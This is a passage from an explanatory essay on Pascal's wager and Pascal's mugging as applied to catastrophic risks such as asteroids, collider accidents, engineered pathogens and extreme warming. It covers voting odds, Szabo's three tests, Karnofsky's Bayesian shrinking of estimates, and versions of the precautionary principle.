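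Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, is more willing to trust common sense. He argues that some arguments for fanaticism count only against crude versions of the moderate view, and that the others raise problems that fanatics also face. If he is right, those problems are no reason to become a fanatic, but moderates still have to work out where to draw the line.

None of this gives critics a simple rule for dismissing a risk, or justifies the other side in multiplying any probability by any payoff. But the most troublesome cases involve chances such as 1 in 10²¹, and nearly everyone in this dispute would take a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic seriously.

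### Three different probabilities

People who agree on the probability of a disaster may still disagree about whether that is the right probability to consider. The chance of disaster, the chance that a programme prevents it and the chance that one person's contribution is decisive can differ enormously. The programme might fail, the disaster might never have happened anyway, or one person's contribution might make no difference.

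| | Chance of disaster | Chance that a programme prevents it | Chance that one contribution is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 1 to 10 km across, over a century | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 2.9 trillion |
| Warming of 6°C or more | 1 in 10 | 1 in 12.5 | 1 in 100 billion |

The asteroid row uses Newberry's estimate that advance warning would have a 1 in 20 chance of preventing the deaths, and assumes a $1,000 contribution to a $1.2 billion search. The climate row uses the earlier example, in which cutting emissions reduces the chance of extreme warming from 10 percent to 2 percent, and divides the credit equally among 8 billion people. These shares are simplifications, since results aren't always proportional to effort, but they show how quickly the numbers shrink.

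Critics can therefore make almost any collective project sound like Pascal's mugging by quoting the last column, while supporters can make it sound urgent by quoting the first. The expected cost of saving a life is about $1.5 million for both the whole asteroid search and a $1,000 share of it, because a smaller contribution has a proportionally smaller chance of mattering.

The gap is much smaller for colliders and dangerous pathogens, because stopping an experiment removes nearly all of its risk, and sometimes one person can stop it. The plaintiffs in Hawaii asked a single judge to halt the Large Hadron Collider. If the judge had been able to do so, the chance that the ruling would prevent a disaster would have nearly equaled the chance of the disaster itself.

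### One vote and one career

Voting shows that a tiny chance of making the difference can be a good reason to act. Lewis cites an estimate that the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the election is. Suppose that 100 million people vote in a country of 300 million, and that the better party would make each resident $1,000 better off. At the lower estimate, a vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the election. Its expected benefit is a thousandth of a cent to the voter but $3,000 to the whole country, which is worth a trip to the polling station for anyone who cares about other people.

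Under a rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million, it would make sense to vote in Iceland but not in India, where one vote is far less likely to decide a national election. This seems wrong, because as the electorate grows, the number of people who benefit rises about as fast as the chance of being decisive falls.

Yudkowsky's view of charities that try to prevent human extinction is similar. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar has only a very small chance of making the difference, and he doesn't regard that as a Pascal's wager. It would be one only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working and somebody used the size of the payoff to cut off discussion of whether the money should go elsewhere. He also rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge impacts when choosing among such projects, because he expects other projects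 to have a moderate chance of success.

By this test, the case for cutting emissions is not a Pascal's wager, because the effort as a whole has a good chance of making a difference. The asteroid search is harder to classify. Its chance of preventing a disaster is only 1 in 2.4 million per century, mainly because there probably isn't an asteroid on its way. If there were, a warning would have a 1 in 20 chance of saving us. A project can have a low chance of mattering because the danger is unlikely or because the remedy is unlikely to work, and Yudkowsky seems to object mainly to the second kind of project.

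Other people think that one person's chance of making a difference still matters when that person would have to give up a lot. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that a 1 percent or 10 percent chance of disaster is an ordinary probability. One reader, who works on AI safety, replied that a typical person can change the risk by only a vanishingly small amount, even if the risk itself is not that small. A career takes most of a lifetime, as Pascal's religious devotion did, while voting takes an hour. Someone might reasonably be unwilling to give up that much even for a 1 percent chance of success.

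Tarsney gives the example of a young woman who is considering a career as a diplomat to help prevent nuclear war. If 10,000 such careers would together reduce the chance of a war that kills a billion people by one percentage point, her share is one in a million, or 1,000 lives in expectation. She could instead take a better-paid job and give $20,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for every $3,500, roughly the cost that Tarsney quotes for one of the best health programmes. Her donations would save about 230 people. Diplomacy has the higher expected value, even though she would almost certainly save nobody that way and would almost certainly save someone by donating.

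If she wants to be fairly sure that she personally helps somebody, she has a good reason to choose the donations. But her personal odds are a poor argument against the diplomatic programme. Each of the 10,000 people could say that their own chance of mattering was one in a million, but they would be dividing up the programme just as the director divided the laboratory's year into days. Together they have a 1 percent chance of preventing the war. Someone could still prefer the group's donations, which would almost certainly save 2.3 million lives, but they would be turning down a probability far larger than the mugger's.

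### A pint for the future of humanity

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugging in which the stakes come from published estimates of humanity's future. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery, which also makes vaccines, needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time. Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one in a million chance that the brewery story is true. The chance that both are true is therefore one in a quadrillion.

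Before telling this story, the stranger had handed Pascal some academic papers about the long-term future. According to these, the Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and a steady population of a billion would mean some 10 quadrillion future lives. One-quadrillionth of that is ten lives, for the price of a pint. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out from some other cause long before then, which reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. He buys the beer after the stranger converts this to 200 days, although the stranger's own figure of about 20,000 days in a life would make it 2,000.

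The mugger's argument depends on counting those future people. If only the 8 billion people now alive counted, the pint would save 0.000008 lives in expectation, or about four hours of one person's life. A charity that saves a life for $3,500 would do about 90 times as much good with the same money. If future people count too, the pint would do over 100 times as much good as the charity, even after allowing for Pascal's objection. Matheny's calculation for asteroids also depended partly on future generations, but it assumed only another 1,000 years of human history, and its odds of an impact came from astronomy.

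Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion doesn't help this Pascal as easily as it helped Bostrom's. The chance of stopping the plague is 1 in a quadrillion, twice the threshold, so he would still have to take it into account. The chance of stopping it and then surviving for the full billion years is about 1 in 100 quadrillion, which he could ignore. Whether he should buy the beer would therefore depend on how he divided up the possible futures.

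Before Pascal leaves, the stranger warns him that the future of humanity will now mug him every waking moment. Driving to one grocery shop takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal tries the many-gods objection, saying that the other shop's bright orange packaging might put some future leader in an aggressive mood, so the two risks cancel out. The stranger replies that they would cancel only if exactly equal, and with so much at stake even the smallest difference would decide where Pascal should shop. But Pascal cannot tell which risk is larger.

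## How can a grounded estimate be told from an invented one?

Balfour's Pascal can't choose between the grocery shops because he has no evidence about either risk. He would be better placed if astronomers told him that a particular asteroid had a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth. A reader in the online discussion *Tactics against antipascal mugging* gives this example and says we should certainly pay for better measurements of the orbit. Another replies that the asteroid doesn't feel like Pascal's mugging, perhaps because we are surer the figure is accurate. If so, people who make the charge of Pascal's wager are often objecting to where a number came from, even when they say it is too small.

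Two coins show why the origin of a number matters. Suppose one has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and the other, which might be biased either way, has never been tossed. For a single bet, the chance of heads is 50 percent with both. But if each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, a standard rule raises the estimate to 50.5 percent for the tested coin and to about 92 percent for the untested one. Philosophers say the estimate for the tested coin has more weight, meaning that more evidence lies behind it and new evidence will move it less.

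The weight of evidence behind a probability doesn't change the value of a single immediate bet, but it does affect what we should do before betting, because a few practice tosses are much more useful with the untested coin than with a tested one. It also affects how easily others can exploit us. As the reader with the asteroid example points out, a clever and selfish person can look for claims that people find more probable than they should, and make a living from them.

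### From counting to guessing

Estimates based on counted frequencies usually carry the most weight. US laboratories recorded 4 accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, and anyone can check the rate calculated from those figures. People can still dispute whether the next case resembles the counted ones, as Fouchier did when he argued that his laboratory was safer than those in the records.

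Researchers can estimate the chance of some very rare disasters from things they can count or measure. Astronomers have never seen a kilometre-wide asteroid hit the Earth, but they can count such asteroids, measure their orbits and calculate how often one should hit. Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear accident in a similar way, from the failure rates of pumps and valves. In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, Franklin contrasts these engineers with philosophers, who are free to invent gods with strange motives and arbitrary payoffs.

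A model of this kind can go wrong by treating failures as independent when they share a cause. If each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood, the chance that both fail is about 11 times as high. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

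A theoretical bound, such as the one for strangelets at Brookhaven, can show that a danger is small enough to accept, but not how large it is.

Judgement alone, which supplied much of Weitzman's estimate for extreme warming, is the weakest support for an estimate. It still has some value, because we can check a forecaster's record. About 100 of every 1,000 events that a good forecaster calls 10 percent likely should happen. We can't check a one-in-a-million judgement this way, because that would take millions of comparable forecasts.

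Most published estimates mix these kinds of support. Lipsitch and Inglesby's multiplies a counted infection rate by a modelled chance of spread and a very uncertain death rate. Calling the whole product grounded would be misleading, and so would dismissing it as a blind guess, as Howard would. A more useful test is to set the least supported factor to its lowest defensible value and check whether the conclusion still holds. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate, for example, most of the expected deaths among people now alive don't depend on the guess about extinction.

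### Szabo's three tests

In 2012 Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, coined the term "Pascal's scams" for movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. His targets included people who warned about AI. The blog post *Probability* (2013) reprints the start of his argument. Szabo wrote that the odds in a lottery are well defined, but in ordinary life a low probability nearly always reflects poor evidence, and we usually can't tell from such evidence whether the chance of something is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. He borrowed Franklin's term for such figures, "low-weight probabilities".

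If we can't tell which of two estimates of a danger is right, we have good reason to distrust either figure, but not to ignore the danger. Suppose the higher estimate is about 1 in 1,000, the lower is far smaller, and we think them equally likely to be right. Their average is about 1 in 2,000, only half the higher figure. To bring the average down to one in a million, we would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that the lower figure was right, and we can't justify that confidence if we can't tell the two apart.

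New evidence should be much more likely to reduce such a probability by some factor than to increase it by the same factor, even if nobody is biased. Szabo wrote that the two are equally likely, then added that human imagination and bias make a reduction more likely. But if a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall were equally likely, the average of the two possible new estimates would be about five times the present one, so the present one would be too low. For the estimate to be consistent, the chance of a tenfold rise must be only 1 in 11. We should therefore expect most alarming guesses to shrink when somebody investigates them, as the one about the asteroid 2024 YR4 did, and this is no evidence that investigating them was a mistake.

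In the online discussion *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, Szabo argued that asteroids, though a low-probability disaster, are probably not a Pascal's scam because they pass three tests. Astronomers can calculate the odds from data, because orbits are fairly predictable. Engineers can simulate ways of deflecting an asteroid and, if necessary, try them. Further observations can make the estimate of the odds more accurate. Szabo thought it quite proper that most of the money had gone to observation rather than to solutions for a problem that nobody had yet described well. He was more sceptical about future diseases, except for specific diseases that scientists understand.

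Szabo did not go through the other three debates, but his tests give mixed results there.

| | Odds calculated from data? | Remedy that can be tested? | Observations that improve the odds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes, and NASA has deflected a small one | Yes |
| Colliders | No, only upper limits | None needed, since the machine can stay off | Yes, of the Moon and dead stars |
| Altered viruses | Partly, from laboratory records | None needed to stop the work | Yes, by recording accidents |
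| Extreme warming | Partly, from climate models | Only in part, since there is no second Earth | Yes, but slowly |

A real danger can fail these tests if it is new to us. In 1900 astronomers knew of just one near-Earth asteroid, so they could not have calculated the odds of an impact. Nobody could have deflected an asteroid either. The Earth was in as much danger from asteroids then as it was a century later, but a warning about them would have failed two of Szabo's tests. The tests measure how much we know about a danger rather than how likely it is. One participant in the discussion objected similarly that it was unfortunate for a threat to have the features Szabo described, but that Szabo had not shown why we should ignore it.

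The tests work better as a guide to what to fund. If we can't calculate the odds but observations would improve our estimate, it makes sense to fund observations. The person who gave the warning in 1900 could reasonably have asked for more photographs of the sky, but not for a fleet of rockets. Kent's request for a more independent review of collider safety was also modest. Testing a remedy matters less when people create the danger themselves, because they can choose not to go ahead with the activity, although they then lose any benefits it would have brought.

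A precaution can pass all three tests and still not be worth taking. Another participant observed that even for a real risk, "some nonzero chance" of preventing disaster isn't enough, and that the chance has to be higher than the alternatives offer for the same cost.

### Shrinking a rough estimate

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (GiveWell, 2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of that charity evaluator, proposed a way to account for the quality of an estimate. One of his examples is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant more, although its average is lower.

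The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by treating every beer as if it already had ten average reviews of 3.66 each. With the same numbers, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70. The ten imaginary reviews act as a prior, our belief before seeing the evidence. The prior largely determines a score based on three real reviews but has little effect on one based on 200.

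Karnofsky applied the same idea to estimates of how much good a donation does. Suppose that an ordinary action has a value of 0, and that the values of different actions follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely values spread.) Someone then estimates that a new project is worth 10. This estimate also has a variance, which is larger if the estimate is rougher. The best guess is an average of the prior value of 0 and the estimate of 10, each weighted by one divided by its variance.

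If the estimate has a variance of 99, the prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/99. The result is

(0 × 1 + 10 × 1/99) / (1 + 1/99) = 0.1

A project that looked ten times better than a good ordinary action is now hardly better than average. A more precise estimate would give a very different result.

| Variance of the estimate | Adjusted value of a project estimated at 10 |
|---|---|
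| 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.1 |

Karnofsky used this adjustment to answer Pascal's mugging. Suppose the mugger claims a value of X, and the claim's typical error (the square root of its variance) is also X. The adjusted value is then X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so promising more makes the offer less attractive. A common alternative is to assume that the mugger is 99.99 percent likely to be wrong and multiply the promise by 0.0001. Even with that heavy discount, the result grows with the promise, so a big enough promise will always justify paying the mugger.

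He was also answering people who had told GiveWell that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. The adjustment is a strong reply to that argument, which depends entirely on the size of the payoff. It is a much weaker objection to an asteroid survey with a measured chance of finding something.

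An estimate can also become more trustworthy if others confirm it. A GiveWell post that develops the model adds a second, independent estimate that is equally rough and gives the same result. Combining the two estimates cuts the variance in half. For a claim of 10 with a typical error of 10, this raises the adjusted value from about 0.1 to about 0.2, and a hundred such estimates would raise it to 5. The estimates do have to be independent, so four reports that all rely on one simulation of how influenza spreads should count as little more than one.

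The optimizer's curse is another reason to shrink the most impressive estimates. Suppose ten projects are equally good, but each estimate of their value has a typical error of 1. On average, the project that looks best will seem about 1.5 better than it is, because it is the one whose value was most overestimated. The dangers reported in newspapers may have been selected in a similar way, since frightening estimates are more likely to be reported.

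In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Coverage Critic doubts that a formal adjustment fixes this in practice, because the adjustment replaces a messy problem with one that requires a prior nobody knows how to specify. GiveWell now takes a less formal approach, described in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It sceptically adjusts the most important inputs instead of taking the data at face value, and plans to check more routinely how much its results change when the inputs do.

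### When the prior is too strong

Karnofsky's method is open to the objection that too strong a prior leads people to ignore new evidence, and he accepts this. In his own example, the typical error of each estimate is as large as the claim. It would then take 100 independent estimates to raise the adjusted estimate to half of a claimed value of 10, and a million for a claimed value of 1,000. An enormous danger would therefore be harder to establish than a moderate one, even if every investigator found the same thing.

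This problem comes from combining a bell-curve prior, which makes extreme values almost impossible, with the assumption that estimates of large values always have large errors. A low prior alone does not cause it. A particular lottery ticket may have a one in 100 million chance of winning, yet a buyer who carefully checks the numbers and finds that they match is right to believe it has won.

A different prior gives a very different answer. Suppose that one claim of this kind in 1,000 is true and the others are worthless. An investigation then produces a result 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The chance that the claim is true rises from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, so a claim worth 1,000 if true has an expected value of about 91. Under Karnofsky's formula, a single rough estimate would have left that expected value at 0.001. But if the prior probability of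 enormous values doesn't fall fast enough as the values grow, the mugger's argument works again.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Karnofsky in the comments. He agreed that extreme estimates usually need shrinking, just as we should expect someone who scores 150 on an IQ test to score lower on a second one. But he thought the bell curve was the wrong shape for Pascal's mugging and for the collider risks in his own paper. Karnofsky objected to that paper, which argued that even a 10 percent chance that its worry about flawed safety reports was justified would make a large difference. Ord's reasoning is sound as long as the number being divided by ten is reasonable, but in the collider case that number was the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knew how to measure.

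The two sides also have to agree on what counts as an ordinary case. Karnofsky asks whether a charity that treats parasitic worms should be compared with other deworming charities, all health charities or every kind of charity. A pandemic warning raises the same difficulty, because the predicted pandemic looks very unlikely when compared with past predictions of doom, nearly all of which failed, but almost routine when compared with past influenza pandemics. The evidence about the virus is the same in both cases, so a critic who relies on a prior should say where it comes from, just as the person giving the warning should explain the estimate.

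### The catastrophe argument

The catastrophe argument, which Marks used in his footnote on asteroids, treats the mere possibility of a catastrophe as enough reason to act, so it requires no estimate of probability. The philosopher Neil Manson analysed it in a 2002 paper about the precautionary principle, the idea that we should sometimes guard against a danger before science has confirmed it.

Manson pointed out that the precautionary principle is a family of principles, which differ in how bad the damage has to be, how much we must know about the link between the activity and the damage, and what the remedy is. The course notes *Precautionary Principle* list some of the options. The damage might have to be serious, irreversible or enough to end civilisation. The link might have to be merely possible, have a non-negligible probability or be predicted by a scientific model.

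The catastrophe argument concerns the most extreme damage but requires the least knowledge, and its usual remedy is a ban. The student essay *Final paper for PHIL321* notes that this closely resembles Pascal's wager, because one terrible outcome decides the matter however improbable it is.

Manson objects that the argument defeats itself, because the ban might also cause a catastrophe. Stich made a similar objection in the debate over gene splicing. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell 2004), which builds on Manson's work, connects this to the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Manson's objection applies only to versions of the principle that treat the bare possibility of catastrophe as enough to justify a ban.

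An argument like Pascal's about catastrophes can rest on more than bare possibility. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller openly uses arguments that parallel Pascal's and those of William James, the American philosopher who defended believing in God without proof. Haller argues that they give even people unmoved by ethics a selfish reason for precaution. The disasters Haller discusses are predicted by models of global systems. Those models are uncertain, and Haller doesn't ask anyone to be convinced by them, but a model's prediction is more than a story that nobody can disprove.

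### When opposite dangers cancel

Manson's objection succeeds because neither side has any evidence. It becomes much weaker once one of them does, as some simple algebra shows. Suppose that a precaution lowers the chance of one disaster by a and raises the chance of another, equally bad disaster by b. If each disaster would cause a loss of L, and the precaution costs C, it is worth taking when

(a − b) × L > C

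If we know only that both disasters are possible, we have no reason to think a is larger than b, and the formula doesn't support the precaution. But suppose L is a million deaths and accident records show that a is about 1 in 1,000. The precaution then prevents 1,000 expected deaths. A critic who imagines an opposite disaster has to show that b is also near 1 in 1,000. If the evidence suggests that b is no more than 1 in 100,000, the opposite disaster offsets only 10 of those 1,000 deaths.

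The critic may rightly say that we can't be sure b is so low, because the precaution could cause a disaster in some way nobody has thought of. But it could also prevent one in an equally unforeseen way. With no evidence for either, it is reasonable to treat these unknown effects as roughly equal and decide using what we do know. The stranger in Balfour's pub could still point out that this is a working assumption and hasn't been proved.

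Many opposite dangers are real. Air bags have killed people, including children in low-speed crashes, but crash records show they save far more lives than they take. The deflection dilemma is a serious objection to keeping nuclear explosives ready for asteroids, because both nuclear weapons and the temptation to misuse them exist. The best general test is to hold an opposite danger to the same standard of evidence as the danger it is supposed to cancel. A critic needs comparable evidence to answer a case based on accident records, but can fairly answer a hypothetical story with another one.

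The critic also has to show that the precaution would increase the opposite danger. Natural influenza pandemics happen, and we know roughly how often, but they count against a ban on gain-of-function research only to the extent that the ban would make them more likely or more deadly. The historical record doesn't measure that effect. The same goes for the claim that cutting emissions could lead to nuclear war. Depressions and wars are real, but b is the increase in the chance of war that a particular climate policy would cause.

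### Repairing the precautionary principle

Some defenders of the precautionary principle try to keep it from becoming the catastrophe argument by requiring a plausible mechanism. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version that applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity could lead to a catastrophe. This rules out Carroll's invisible aliens and the fatal dropped pencil, because nobody can describe how either disaster would happen.

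Requiring a mechanism does not rule out strangelets, since physicists had described each step that a strangelet disaster would need. Nor does it rule out the plague in Balfour's story, because a secret group could in principle release a virus. A mechanism shows how something could happen, but even a very improbable event can have a clear one, as winning a lottery does.

The requirement can also exclude real dangers. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump by recording where the victims lived. Most doctors then blamed bad air and found Snow's explanation implausible, but his evidence was good enough to justify removing the pump's handle. A sensible version of the principle should accept either a credible mechanism or a reliable pattern in the data. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists and activists drew up in 1998, allows for this by calling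 for precautions even if some cause-and-effect relationships "are not fully established scientifically".

A second repair is to consider what the precaution costs. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, states only that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This excludes ruinous spending on remote dangers, and it also answers Manson's objection if any new dangers the precaution creates count as costs. But nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the damage is, so the Rio wording requires the estimate that the catastrophe argument was meant to avoid. Turner and Hartzell complain that the Wingspread version does not settle such matters, including how much precaution is too much.

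The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also describes versions of the precautionary principle that reverse the burden of proof, so that people who want to do something risky have to show that it is safe. Szabo takes the opposite view, that sceptics don't have to disprove a half-plausible catastrophe, or pay to prevent it, just because someone has described it. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on how much proof it requires. If the builders of a collider have to exclude every conceivable disaster, they cannot meet the burden, and an imagined catastrophe is again enough to stop the project. The physicists at Brookhaven and CERN tried to do roughly what a narrower rule would require, which is to answer specific, published objections.

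Philosophers also disagree about whether any version of the precautionary principle can serve as a decision rule. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle conflicts with other reasonable rules of choice. On his reading, we should always prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, so no benefit could justify even the slightest increase in risk. This amounts to treating the catastrophe as infinitely bad. Boyer-Kassem replies that this reading does not state the principle adequately, and that Peterson wrongly assumes we can always weigh catastrophes against ordinary benefits. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* answers that the conflict also arises when probabilities are very uncertain and outcomes are hard to compare.

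In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more limited principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because maximin ignores probabilities, Gardiner restricts it to special circumstances, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and face outcomes they could not accept under the other options. Gardiner adds that only realistic outcomes should count.

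These conditions exclude most of the cases that make precaution look absurd. Asteroids fall outside the rule because astronomers can estimate the odds of an impact reasonably well, so we can weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. Gain-of-function research probably does too, since its defenders hope it will save lives in a natural pandemic, and few people would say they care little about that. Gardiner thought climate change might meet the conditions. People who expect emissions cuts to keep poor countries poor would disagree, because they think the cuts would sacrifice much more than a little extra comfort.

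Even when the conditions hold, maximin is useful only if a precaution removes the worst outcome. In Buchak's example, it gives no reason to prefer either of the two climate policies, because both might still end in 6°C of warming.

The condition that outcomes be realistic is the most important protection against invented dangers, and also the hardest to apply. With colliders, the argument was largely about whether a disaster was realistic. Many people would give up a discovery in physics to protect the Earth, so someone who thinks dangerous strangelets are a serious possibility can use Gardiner's rule to oppose the machine, while someone who accepts the evidence from the Moon and the stars can say the rule doesn't apply. They would have to go back to the physics to settle their disagreement.
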